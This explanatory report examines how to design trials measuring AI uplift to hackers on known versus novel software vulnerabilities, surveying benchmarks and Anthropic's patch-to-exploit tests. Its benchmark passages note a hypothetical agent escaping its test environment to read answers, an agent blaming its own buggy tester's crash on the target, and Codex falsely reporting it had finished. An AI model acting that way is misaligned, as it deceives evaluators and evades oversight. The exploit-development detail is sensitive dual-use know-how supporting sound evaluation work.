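# Known and novel software vulnerabilities as tasks in trials of AI uplift to hackers

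## Known vulnerabilities, novel vulnerabilities and uplift trials

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do something it should not. An exploit is code or input that uses the flaw to gain something, such as control of the machine running the program. A known vulnerability, also called an n-day or one-day, is one that has been publicly disclosed, usually together with a patch that some systems have not yet installed. A novel vulnerability, or zero-day, is one that the software's maintainers do not know about or that has no patch yet.

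Researchers run uplift trials to measure whether AI makes people better hackers. They give one group access to AI, withhold it from another, and compare how both do on the same attack task. They have to choose whether that task is to exploit a publicly known vulnerability or to find one that nobody has reported. There are reasonable arguments that AI would help more with either task, so the results of a trial on one may not apply to the other.

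### The life of a vulnerability

The early stages of a vulnerability's life are unusually well dated for a flaw in React, a popular library for building websites. Version 19.0 introduced the flaw through an error in how React's server components decode incoming data. An attacker could use the error to run code on a web server without logging in. React (2025) gives no date for the discovery, but Lachlan Davidson, a security researcher, reported the flaw privately on 29 November 2025 through Meta's bug bounty programme. Such programmes pay outsiders for each valid report, and many take part. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, counts about 7,200 external people and teams credited with at least one vulnerability in 2024.

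Meta's researchers confirmed the flaw the next day, and a fix existed by 1 December. The React team spent two days testing the fix with hosting providers and other software projects, then released it on 3 December and disclosed the flaw as CVE-2025-55182. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities, with a standard identifier, a date and the products affected. The flaw, which the press nicknamed React2Shell, was an n-day from 3 December on.

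On the day of disclosure, Help Net Security's *Max-severity vulnerability in React, Node.js patched, update ASAP (CVE-2025-55182)* reported no known attacks and no confirmed public exploit. Within hours, attackers were scanning for vulnerable servers and trying to break in, according to Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief*. *React2Shell Reflections* (Jones, 2026) reports that exploit code that worked against any vulnerable server was public within 30 hours of the patch.

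Jones calls that code a proof of concept, as people in the industry often do. In the stricter sense, a proof of concept is an input that triggers a vulnerability, for example by crashing the program, without giving the attacker control. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, point out that such an input shows only that an attacker can reach the bug. Getting from a crash to control of the machine can take considerable further work, so a trial that counts crashes as successes measures an easier task than one that counts exploits.

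The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and its installation on a given system, so it can differ from machine to machine. It can begin before the vendor releases an update, because open-source projects write their fixes in public. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, a report from the AI company Anthropic, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) found a median of 19 days between a security fix appearing in the Firefox browser's source code and the release that delivered it to users.

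React2Shell is too recent to show how long a flaw persists after it is disclosed. Log4j, a logging tool that thousands of other software packages contain, is a better case. Its developers introduced the flaw in 2013, according to a US Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) report quoted in README's *‘Once-in-a-generation’ Log4j vulnerability could linger for a decade*. MITRE's *Log4Shell and Endemic Vulnerabilities in Open Source Libraries* (2022) recounts that a researcher at Alibaba discovered it in late 2021 and reported it to them. The flaw had therefore existed for roughly eight years without the maintainers knowing. The CSRB expects unpatched copies to stay in use for "perhaps a decade or longer".

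Few vulnerabilities have such a complete record. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) tried to rebuild timelines from open, machine-readable records for 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. They found a disclosure date for 98% of them but a patch date for only 15.7%, and they could not find the date when someone informed the vendor for any of them.

Sources define "zero-day" differently. Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic mean a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about, so the React flaw stopped being one on 29 November, four days before anybody could install a patch. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's yearly review (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), counts vulnerabilities that attackers exploited before a patch was public, and found 90 in 2025. On the evidence above, the React flaw was never a zero-day by Google's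 definition. A flaw that a participant discovers during a trial would be a zero-day by Anthropic's definition, but not by Google's unless attackers exploited it before a patch was public.

### How an uplift trial works

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign participants to a group with AI or a control group without it. This spreads skill, motivation and experience across both groups, so if the groups are large enough, a difference in their results comes from the AI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial with 157 participants.

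Uplift is the improvement in performance that access to AI causes. For success rates it is a subtraction:

uplift = (share of the AI group that succeeds) − (share of the control group that succeeds)

If 30 of 100 people succeed with AI and 20 of 100 succeed without it, the uplift is 10 percentage points. Researchers can also report the ratio, 1.5, which sounds more impressive but is less informative about how many more people can now do the task. To measure uplift in speed, researchers compare how long each group takes. This comparison can mislead because only people who finish have a finishing time. If AI helps some weak participants finish late who would otherwise have failed, the average finishing time in the AI group may rise, and AI will appear to have slowed people down even though it made nobody slower.

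The meaning of "uplift" also varies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for such trials, notes that OpenAI has used the word for the change in performance from one model version to the next, with no human participants involved. It adds that "uplift" implies an improvement, whereas a treatment may have no effect or a negative one.

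Tests of an AI system working alone measure what the system can do, not how much it helps people. Xiao and colleagues gave Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, 18 security patches for Firefox, and it built 8 working exploits on its own. They conclude that a lone operator with no specialised expertise can now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon. The experiment is good evidence of the model's abilities, but it had no human operators and no control group, so it doesn't show how many such people would get the model to do this or how many would have managed without it. A system can solve most tasks alone and still give little uplift, if people solve those tasks anyway. It can also solve none alone but help a person past the step where they were stuck.

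*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, describes basic internet access without AI tools as the usual arrangement for a control group. It also notes that search engines now include AI and that participants may use commercial chatbots after hours, both of which shrink the measured difference between the groups. In a hacking trial, internet access also gives the control group the CVE catalogue and every published exploit.

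### Two hypotheses about where AI helps most

One hypothesis is that AI helps most with published flaws, because there is so much information to guide it. An advisory names the affected component and the type of error. The patch reveals more, because an attacker can compare the software before and after the fix and work back from the changes to the flaw. Xiao and colleagues call the patch a roadmap to the bug, but report that following it used to be slow, specialised work. They cite a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit. On this view, few attackers have the skill to read unfamiliar code, even with a clear clue. A language model can supply much of that skill, and it can explain the advisory to somebody who would not have understood it.

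The rival hypothesis is that AI gives hackers more uplift in finding unknown vulnerabilities than in exploiting known ones. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists finding unknown vulnerabilities among the bottlenecks of a zero-day attack, because it is extremely difficult and takes deep expertise. It predicts that AI will speed up this work by analysing code at scale. Novel vulnerabilities also leave more room for uplift in a trial, because the control group is less likely to succeed. If a known flaw has a published exploit, people without AI can download it too. If 85% of them succeed this way, AI can add at most 15 percentage points. If perhaps 5% can find an unknown flaw unaided, AI can add up to 95. But if the search is so hard that nobody in either group finds anything, measured uplift is zero.

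Few vulnerabilities in the CVE catalogue have a public exploit. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite a study by Householder and colleagues that found public exploit code for 3,164 of 75,807 CVE entries, about 4%. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) gives a figure of 2.5% for exploits on GitHub, the main code-sharing site. The share is much higher among vulnerabilities that attackers have used. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's own data, 36.4% of these have a recorded public exploit, though the records may miss some exploits.

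The timing of a trial also matters, because public exploits can appear soon after a vulnerability is disclosed. For severe vulnerabilities with known exploitation and a public proof of concept, *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) found that the proof of concept appeared a median of 12 days after disclosure. Householder and colleagues found a median of 2 days and a mean of 91, so most exploits in their sample appeared almost at once and a few appeared very late. A control group given React2Shell on the evening of 3 December 2025 would have had to build its own exploit. A few days later, Infosecurity Magazine's *React2Shell Under Active Exploitation by China-Nexus Hackers* reported several working exploits.

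The disagreement therefore depends partly on which published flaws the designers pick. If they picked at random from the catalogue, the control group would seldom find a finished exploit, and the trial would be a fair test of the first hypothesis. The control group probably would find one for a famous flaw in old software, and uplift would then look small for a reason that has little to do with AI.

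### Publication status and information given

These arguments involve two variables that people often conflate. Publication status is whether the flaw is public, and the information condition is how much the organisers tell the participant about it, from nothing to a full description. Designers can set the two independently, which gives four kinds of task.

| | Participant receives a description of the flaw | Participant receives no information about the flaw |
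|---|---|---|
| **Published flaw** | Build an exploit for an outdated browser, with the advisory and the patch in hand | Break into a web shop that runs outdated software with a flaw in the CVE catalogue, with no hint of which flaw |
| **Unpublished flaw** | Build an exploit from the designers' full description of a flaw that nobody has made public | Find a flaw in a program and exploit it, with only the program to go on |

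*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), a set of test tasks for AI agents, illustrates how the variables get mixed up. It contains 40 critical flaws in web applications, all of which entered the CVE catalogue between 1 May and 14 June 2024. In the "one-day" setting, the agent receives the catalogue's description of the flaw. In the "zero-day" setting, it receives the application's address and a list of attack goals, and has to find the flaw itself. Both settings use the same 40 public flaws, and only the information given to the agent differs. OpenAI adopted the "zero-day" label for its own runs of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that the model gets neither a description nor the source code in those runs.

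The label would mislead badly in a trial with people. A participant with a browser might look up the application's version number in the catalogue and find the flaw described there, perhaps with an exploit attached. The trial would then test searching instead of discovery. Without internet access, the AI group might still have the answer, because a model trained after June 2024 may have learned it from the advisory. Exposure of a model or a participant to the answer before or during a test is called contamination, and here it would be mistaken for uplift.

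When the flaw is public and the participant receives a description, the task resembles an attack during the patch gap. Xiao and colleagues built a version of this task for AI systems working alone, using 21 flaws in the core of Windows from January and February 2026, later than the training data of any model they tested. They supplied the software from before and after the patch, along with Microsoft's advisory. Choosing recent flaws keeps the answer out of a model's training data, but human participants who are online could still find it, because other people may have written about the flaw since.

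Tasks based on "described" vulnerabilities also vary widely in how much information they supply. In their Firefox test, Xiao and colleagues gave the model the code change but withheld the advisory text. ExploitGym, one of the benchmarks Cheng and colleagues report on, supplies a description of the flaw and an input that already triggers it, which removes a large part of the participant's work.

Giving both groups a full description of an unpublished flaw is very useful in a trial, because the difference between the groups then measures only help with exploitation. Both start with the same information, and provided the designers have kept the flaw secret, no exploit can be found through a search engine and the answer is not in any model's training data. Outside a trial, an attacker would receive a vulnerability in this form only by buying it or getting it from a colleague who found it.

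Without a description of the vulnerability, participants have to find it themselves. The nearest example again comes from an AI system working without human participants. Mythos Preview found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, over about 1,000 runs that cost less than $20,000 altogether, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days*. A trial would give people a program like OpenBSD and a limited number of hours, and would have to allow for many of them finding nothing.

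Comparing a published flaw, given with its advisory, to an unpublished flaw, given with no information, changes both publication status and the description participants receive. If AI helped more with the published flaw, the advisory might be the cause, or the flaw might have been in the model's training data. If it helped less, the control group might have downloaded an exploit. The first hypothesis depends on the value of guidance, which designers can isolate by varying the description while keeping publication status the same. The second depends on how much public exploits help the control group. To measure that, designers have to keep the description constant and compare published flaws with unpublished ones of similar difficulty.

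## What each task asks of a participant and how success is checked

An attacker exploiting a known vulnerability has to understand the flaw, set up a copy of the affected software, trigger the flaw, use it to take control of the machine and make the exploit work reliably. An attacker looking for a novel vulnerability has to choose a program, learn how it works, guess where it might go wrong, test the guesses and discard the wrong ones. AI may help a lot with some of these steps and little with others, so measured uplift depends on which steps the organisers leave to participants and what they accept as success.

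### Exploiting a known vulnerability

A participant starts by reading about the vulnerability. Its entry in the CVE catalogue contains only a short summary, and any technical detail is in the reports the entry links to. A participant who wants the patch may have to search for it, because open-source developers publish security fixes among their ordinary changes. *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (2011) measures this effort as the number of patches an attacker must examine to find one that fixes a vulnerability. If the organisers provide the right patch, the participant only has to examine one.

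When software's source code is secret, participants can compare only the compiled programs and must work out what they do, which is called reverse engineering. According to *CyberBinGym* (2026), a benchmark for such tasks, building an exploit this way has often taken days or weeks.

A patch shows what the developers changed, but it may not show how to trigger the original flaw. Developers sometimes include a test with the fix, which can contain an input that triggers the flaw. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined the patches for 26,803 CVE entries and found no test files in 70.2% of them. In 97.1% of cases, the fix was in the public code before the CVE entry appeared, with a median gap of 18 days. An attacker who watches the code may therefore have the patch but no advisory, and a trial can recreate this by giving participants only the patch.

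The next job is to get the vulnerable version running, because an attacker needs a copy to practise on. Building one can take experts hours. *Understanding the Reproducibility of Crowd-reported Security Vulnerabilities*, by Mu, Cuevas and colleagues, describes how five experienced analysts spent 3,600 hours trying to reproduce 368 disclosed flaws in Linux software, almost ten hours per flaw. All were memory errors, which let an attacker tamper with a program's memory.

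Using one report from a popular security forum, the analysts reproduced the flaw between 4.5% and 43.8% of the time. With every public reference and sensible default settings, they reached 54.9%. Debugging and educated guesses raised this to 95.9%. More than 87% of the reports left out installation details, but the analysts could usually guess these. They had more trouble with the 11.7% of reports that lacked the triggering input and the 26.4% that didn't explain how to trigger the flaw. The analysts were experts who only had to reproduce the flaw, so a trial that gives novices a bare advisory may mostly measure whether they can get old software to crash.

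Turning a crash into control of the program is harder still. In *I'm trying to learn... and I'm shooting myself in the foot*, Mattei, Pellegrini and colleagues watched 37 beginners make 51 attempts at four small programs, each with a deliberate flaw. They could program in C but had little or no experience with such exercises. They had an hour, the source code, the internet, a sheet listing every command they needed and a hint every ten minutes. They succeeded in 41% of the attempts.

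The researchers counted 182 mistakes while participants were constructing the final input and 89 while they were working out where in that input a memory address should go, but only 8 while they were identifying the type of flaw and 7 while they were locating it. The first hint named the flaw and the second gave its location, so nobody stayed stuck on those steps for long, and the low counts don't show that recognising a flaw is easy. Thirty participants made no progress in identifying the flaw until the first hint arrived, and before then many did not know what to type into a search engine.

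Making an exploit work reliably is a separate demand. Eight of the beginners had a solution that worked on their own copy of the program but could not get it to work on the remote server. The researchers had also switched off standard defences, such as the random rearrangement of memory, that can make an exploit succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Professionals care about reliability because a failed exploit can crash the target or alert its owner. In *Understanding Hackers' Work*, Happe and Cito (2023) interviewed twelve people who test companies' security by attacking them. Interviewees considered many automated attacks too "loud" or "unstable" to use early in a job.

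### Finding a novel vulnerability

A search for unknown flaws begins with a decision about where to look. Nosco, Marrero and colleagues, in *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, express the choice as a formula:

profit = (likelihood of success × value of success) − (time required × skill required)

The formula is a rough guide for team leaders, since nobody can measure these quantities in advance. The researchers, most of them from the US military, compared two ways of choosing targets. In the first, a team studied a few programs in depth. In the second, beginners ran simple automated tests on many programs and passed the difficult ones to more experienced colleagues. The second approach found more bugs, as the news site CyberScoop reported. Choosing targets well evidently matters, and a trial that assigns everyone the same program cannot measure how much AI helps people choose.

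Votipka (2020), in *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery*, interviewed 15 hackers and 10 software testers about how they look for vulnerabilities. They first gather background on the program, including bugs that other people have reported. Then they learn how the program works, identify the parts an outsider can reach, and try inputs that it might mishandle, repeating these steps until something looks like a vulnerability. Hackers and testers described much the same process. The main difference was that the hackers had seen more kinds of vulnerability, which helped them decide what to try and recognise problems.

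Experts break a program into meaningful pieces and quickly identify what they can ignore, while novices tend to jump around, according to *Toward Improving Binary Program Comprehension via Embodied Immersion* (2024), a survey that draws partly on studies of ordinary source code. Most of the code in a large program is irrelevant to any one flaw, so knowing what to ignore may save more time than reading quickly. One of Nosco's co-authors told CyberScoop that newcomers to US defence teams often fall behind in this work and hand the harder problems to their supervisors.

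Most guesses are wrong, and finding that out can take a long time. Happe and Cito explain that an error message may indicate a vulnerability, a working filter or a harmless bug. Their interviewees typically had five to ten days for a penetration test, which is an attack on a single system at its owner's request. They often abandoned reverse engineering for lack of time. One of Votipka's hackers spent a summer on a complex program and found nothing. He then read bug reports for similar programs, returned to the original program and found a vulnerability in about a month. This is only one person's recollection, but it suggests that a trial lasting an afternoon would miss much of what skilled people can do.

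Finally, the finder has to judge how serious the flaw is. All ten of Votipka's testers and twelve of the hackers stressed that they had to convince developers a flaw was worth fixing. A criminal doesn't have to convince anyone but still needs to know whether the flaw gives access to anything valuable.

### What the control group already has

When a working exploit is public, a known-vulnerability task tests whether participants can find it, recognise that it fits their target and run it. When only a patch is public, the task tests whether they can work back from the patch to the flaw and build an exploit themselves. This difference can have a large effect on measured uplift.

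Suppose that a participant without AI has a 50% chance of understanding a flaw from its patch, an 80% chance of setting up the software, a 50% chance of triggering the flaw and a 20% chance of using it to gain control. Each chance assumes success at the previous steps, so the overall success rate is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 4%. Suppose also that AI raises the three lower chances to 80%. The AI group's success rate is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%.

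Now suppose somebody has published an exploit, and 90% of people find it without AI and 95% with it. They still have to set up the software, so 72% succeed without AI and 76% with it. The table adds two other versions of the task. All the figures are invented, and they assume that people who receive a triggering input can skip the steps of understanding and triggering the flaw.

| What participants can obtain | What counts as success | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
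|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Control of the machine | 4% | 41% | 37 points |
| Patch | A crash | 20% | 51% | 31 points |
| Patch and a triggering input | Control of the machine | 16% | 64% | 48 points |
| Working exploit | Control of the machine | 72% | 76% | 4 points |

Supplying a triggering input makes the task easier for both groups, but it also raises uplift from 37 to 48 percentage points. This is because more people reach the last step, where the AI in this example helps most. The ratio of the two groups' success rates falls, however, from about ten to four. Organisers could therefore report that supplying the input made AI either more or less valuable, depending on which measure they chose.

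A public exploit helps the control group only if people can find it and are willing to use it. Ten of the beginners Mattei and colleagues observed were reluctant to read published solutions to similar exercises, even though the researchers encouraged them to use anything online. One thought it would "ruin the fun". If control participants avoid a public exploit for this reason while a chatbot gives it to the AI group, the measured uplift will include the effect of their reluctance. Organisers should tell both groups plainly that they may use published exploits.

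Trials also have to keep AI away from the control group. Twelve of the 37 beginners used chatbots in sessions between April 2023 and April 2024. One got a chatbot to solve an entire exercise. Another accepted a wrong conversion from a chatbot and then used the wrong position in the input. Seven discarded correct answers because they suspected an error. Current models are much stronger, so secret use would probably matter more now.

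### Checking an exploit

An exploit for a known flaw is fairly easy to check. Organisers run it on the vulnerable and patched versions of the software and count it only if it works on the vulnerable version alone, because an exploit that works on both must use some other flaw. Xiao and colleagues used this check when they tested AI systems. Ideally the two versions differ only by the fix for that flaw. If a release fixes several flaws at once, a participant could exploit the wrong one and still pass.

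Organisers can test whether participants can control a program, not just crash it, by asking them to retrieve a random string from a file that the program should not let outsiders read. Capture-the-flag hacking contests work this way. Giving each participant a different string prevents copying.

The string proves that somebody reached the file, but not that they used the intended flaw. In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) give the hypothetical example of an AI agent that breaks out of its test environment and reads the answers from the host computer. In an uplift trial, an agent used by a participant in the AI group might do this without the participant noticing. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest hiding other random values where an honest solver has no reason to look. If one turns up in a participant's work, the organisers know that the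 result is unreliable. The organisers can also rerun each submitted exploit on a fresh machine, which would expose a string obtained some other way.

Measuring an exploit's reliability takes repeated runs. An exploit that works one time in ten is of little use against a single closely monitored server, but it may be good enough for a criminal who attacks thousands. Before seeing any results, organisers should decide how many runs an exploit must pass, because a threshold set afterwards could be chosen to favour either group.

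### Scoring a search for new flaws

If organisers plant one flaw in a program, they can score the search in nearly the same way, because they know the answer and can make a patched version themselves. However, the program may also contain flaws they don't know about. A participant who finds one of these has done what the task was supposed to measure, so recording a failure would be wrong, but that flaw may have been much easier to find than the planted one. Organisers can therefore report both the share of participants who found the planted flaw and the share who found any genuine flaw.

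An open-ended search has no answer key, so somebody has to examine every report, and some will be wrong. Abdelnabi and colleagues describe an AI agent writing a flawed tester program and, when that program crashes, attributing the crash to the target. A scoring system that checks only for crashes would give credit for this, but running the submission against an untouched copy of the target would catch the error.

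False reports matter especially in an uplift trial because AI can help people write more reports without helping them find more flaws. The main score should count only confirmed flaws. The share of false reports is also worth publishing, since an attacker would waste time on each one. Judges should not know which group a report came from, because their opinion of AI could affect borderline decisions.

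How to count duplicate findings depends on what the trial measures. If ten participants independently find the same flaw, a trial of individual ability should credit all ten, but a trial of how many different flaws a group could add to an attacker's supply should count the ten reports as one. A single participant can also produce duplicates, because one error in the code may cause crashes in several places.

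The number of vulnerabilities a person finds is a poor measure of skill, even after organisers remove duplicates. In Votipka's sample, three of the ten testers said they had found more than 500 vulnerabilities, compared with two of the fifteen hackers, although the hackers rated their own skill higher. Votipka notes that people who concentrated on web applications reported more vulnerabilities, generally less complex ones. A trial that counts every flaw equally would reward collecting minor ones. Organisers can avoid this by setting severity levels in advance and reporting results for each level separately.

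Nobody knows how many flaws an open-ended target contains, and no general procedure can establish whether it has any. If the AI group finds three flaws and the control group finds one, the comparison is still fair because both searched the same program, but the three could be all the flaws there were or a small fraction of them. If neither group finds anything, the organisers can't tell whether the search was too hard or there was nothing to find.

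A planted flaw removes that doubt but makes the task less realistic. Participants who know that a flaw exists can keep looking when a professional would sensibly give up, and an artificial flaw may stand out from the surrounding code. A planted flaw is probably still the better main task for measuring uplift, because success means the same thing for everyone. An open-ended search gives a better idea of what people would find in real software, but it needs more time and more participants to produce a clear result.

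### Where the two tasks overlap

The ability to build an exploit also affects how well people do at discovery. Nosco and colleagues count a bug as a vulnerability only when someone has proved that an attacker can exploit it. In one of their examples, automated tests make a web browser crash in six ways. A moderately skilled hacker cannot exploit any of the crashes and passes them to an expert. In a trial that required proof, the first hacker would score zero despite finding all the bugs.

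Somebody who is weak at building exploits may fail to exploit a genuine vulnerability, wrongly dismiss it as a false lead, and spend the remaining hours elsewhere. AI that helped this person only with exploitation would therefore still raise their score in a discovery trial. AI that is good at spotting flaws would also raise scores on known vulnerabilities, because a participant who has only a patch must spot the flaw in unfamiliar code before exploiting it.

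Organisers can separate these effects by recording when each participant first identifies the correct code, triggers the flaw and gains control. If both groups locate a flaw equally often but more of the AI group gain control of the machine, the AI helped with exploitation, even if the organisers meant to test discovery. They could also accept a well-argued report without an exploit, which would make the task a purer test of discovery. The judges would then have to decide whether each suspected flaw was real, and might have to build some of the exploits themselves to find out.

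## How AI systems working alone perform on known and novel vulnerabilities

In 2024, an AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of published vulnerabilities when given their descriptions from the CVE catalogue, but only 7% without them. An agent is a language model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a terminal and a web browser. Fang, Bindu and colleagues concluded in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) that finding a vulnerability is harder than exploiting one. Current models are far stronger than GPT-4, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The comparison still matters because later studies use the same design and share some of its weaknesses.

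### How much the description helped GPT-4

The set contained 15 vulnerabilities, so 87% is 13 of them and 7% is one. If the 15 had been a random sample of published flaws, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 60% to 98% with the description and from almost zero to 32% without it. The gap is too large to be luck, but its size is very uncertain. The sample was not random, because Fang and colleagues chose open-source software in which they could reproduce the flaw. Most of the flaws were in web applications.

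The 87% also includes any flaw the agent exploited at least once in five attempts. On a single attempt, the agent succeeded 40% of the time. The lower figure matters more when a failed attempt would alert the target.

Contamination could have raised the score through GPT-4's training data or through web search. The training data ended in November 2023, and 11 of the 15 flaws became public after that. The agent exploited 9 of those 11, so memory can't explain most of the result. But it could also search the web, where people may already have published exploits for the newer flaws, and it knew from the description what to search for. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often GPT-4 built an exploit itself and how often it could have copied one.

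The score fell to 7% partly because the agent failed to exploit most of the flaws it found. Without descriptions, it identified the correct flaw in 5 of the 15 cases but exploited only one of them. If it had exploited those five at the rate it achieved with descriptions, its overall score would have been about 29%. The descriptions evidently helped it exploit flaws as well as find them, but five cases are too few to estimate by how much.

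Some of the difficulty came from the agent's design. Without a description, it tended to choose one type of attack and try variations of it, and it did not go back to other types. It took an average of 21 actions without the description and 24 with it, although the search should have needed far more. Fang and colleagues suspect this was partly because GPT-4 could handle only a limited amount of text at once. The result is therefore weak evidence of how hard discovery is for an agent that can continue for hours.

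### Later tests with and without descriptions

CVE-Bench made the same comparison in 2025 with its 40 web flaws. Zhu and colleagues tested three agents, all using GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and gave each agent five attempts of at most 30 steps. The best success rates were 25% with a description and 13% without. (The paper's introduction gives 13% as the rate with a description, but its results and conclusion match the figures here.) A description nearly doubled the best score, whereas in the 2024 study it had multiplied the score by 13. The two studies used different flaws, agents and limits, so the smaller gap doesn't show that models had become better at discovery.

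One of the three agents, AutoGPT, did better over five attempts without the description than with it. Zhu and colleagues read its logs and found that it had exploited easier flaws than the ones in the catalogue. In a payroll program, for example, the catalogue entry described a flaw in one page, but AutoGPT got in through the login form, which had an easier flaw of the same type. The scoring system counted this as a success because it checked only for eight outcomes, such as an unauthorised administrator login, not which flaw the agent had used. A description can therefore lower a score by directing the agent to a harder flaw than it would have found by itself, and the same could happen to people in an uplift trial.

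Another of the agents depended heavily on sqlmap, a free program that automatically tests websites for a common type of database flaw and that people can run without AI. Access to a database accounted for 68% of this agent's successes when it had no description of the vulnerability, and Zhu and colleagues attribute that to sqlmap.

A more recent benchmark, AgentXploit-Bench, measures discovery and exploitation separately. In *AgentXploit*, Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built it from 72 published flaws in 12 open-source projects for building or running AI agents. They tested a system in which one agent searches the source code for flaws and another tries to exploit what the first finds. Both agents used GPT-5.1-Codex, an OpenAI model for programming. The results are averages over three runs, with one attempt per flaw in each run.

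| Mode | What the system receives | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit-only | A description of the flaw, the goal of the attack and the running software | A working exploit | 88.0% |
| Analysis-only | The source code | Identifying the flaw and how an attacker could reach it | 71.8% |
| End-to-end | The source code and the running software | Finding the flaw and exploiting it | 59.3% |

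If success at the two stages were independent, the end-to-end rate would be 0.718 × 0.880, or about 63%, close to the actual 59.3%. In the run that Liang and colleagues examined in detail, the system failed on 29 flaws, 20 of which it never found and 9 of which it found but could not exploit. It therefore exploited 43 of the 52 flaws it found, or 83%, compared with GPT-4's one in five. The comparison is loose, because Liang and colleagues supplied the source code and used different flaws. Still, discovery was clearly the larger obstacle for this system, which supports what Fang and colleagues concluded on weaker evidence.

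All 72 flaws were public, and most had probably been published before the model's training ended. To test whether the system was just recognising familiar code, Liang and colleagues renamed functions and variables, deleted comments and moved files in 20 of the tasks. The share of flaws it found fell only from 71.7% to 68.3%, which is good evidence that the system did not depend on names or file locations. The test doesn't rule out contamination, because a model that had learned the substance of an advisory could still apply it to the altered code.

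Liang and colleagues also ran the same model in Codex, OpenAI's general programming agent, which scored 38.4% end to end. In 92 of its 216 runs, Codex reported that it was finished when it had not succeeded, and in 88 of those it still had budget left. When the researchers told it to continue and allowed it as much text as their own system, its score rose to 46.3%. Discovery scores therefore depend partly on how long an agent keeps searching.

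### From patches to exploits in Firefox and Windows

The most detailed public test on recent n-days, which Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic published in June 2026, used 18 Firefox patches and 21 Windows patches. Six Anthropic models attempted the Firefox flaws, and fewer attempted the Windows ones.

For each Firefox flaw, the model received the source code change that fixed it, the name of the affected component, the severity rating, and copies of the software from before and after the fix. The researchers removed the developers' own test, which might have shown how to trigger the flaw. The model had a terminal and a text editor but no internet access. It attacked only the part of Firefox that runs web pages' JavaScript code, so a successful attack did not by itself compromise the whole browser.

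Microsoft doesn't publish the Windows source code, so for those flaws the model received the compiled programs and an automatic reconstruction of their code. It also received a comparison of the two versions and Microsoft's advisory. Its task was to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control of the machine. An attacker could use such an exploit only after getting a program to run on the victim's computer in some other way.

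The models had three attempts at each flaw. The table compares Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected partners, with Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest publicly available model in the test.

| Task | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: proof of concept (a crash) | 11 of 18 | 14 of 18 |
| Firefox: working exploit | 2 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Windows: proof of concept (a crash) | 15 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
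| Windows: working exploit | 0 of 21 | 8 of 21 |

The two models were fairly close at causing crashes, but Mythos Preview was much better at turning crashes into control. Older models were further behind. Opus 4.5 could crash Firefox with only 2 of the flaws, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each produced one Firefox exploit. On Windows, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each produced 13 crashes and no exploits. A benchmark that counted only crashes would not have shown most of the difference between Mythos Preview and the others.

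Mythos Preview was also more consistent. In a separate test with 50 attempts at each of the 18 Firefox flaws, it produced a crash every time for 7 of them. Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one.

Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox crash in about 12 minutes and 13 of the 14 within 40 minutes. Its first exploit took just under an hour and the last about 12 hours, longer than the single afternoon in Xiao and colleagues' conclusion. These are the fastest times from several attempts, so a typical attempt would be slower. On Windows, it produced the first crash in 31 minutes and all 18 within six hours, for about $2,200 in total. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. These times exclude about two hours the researchers spent preparing the reconstructed code for all the flaws.

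Microsoft's advisories had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview produced crashes for 13 of them and gained full control using one rated "unlikely". The ratings reflect what human researchers find practical to exploit. If AI changes what is practical, trial designers can't rely on these ratings to predict which tasks will be hard for participants with AI.

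Anthropic ran its public models without their safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse or block harmful requests. This is reasonable in a test of what a model can do, but an ordinary user of Opus 4.8 would probably have run into refusals. As the developer, Anthropic also has mixed incentives, because impressive results help promote its models but also draw attention to their risks.

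### Whether newer models are better at discovery

Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was a major advance in finding vulnerabilities and in exploiting them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and found the claim about exploitation much better supported.

One analysis combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, was about three months ahead. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits, so the index provides little evidence of how well models find vulnerabilities.

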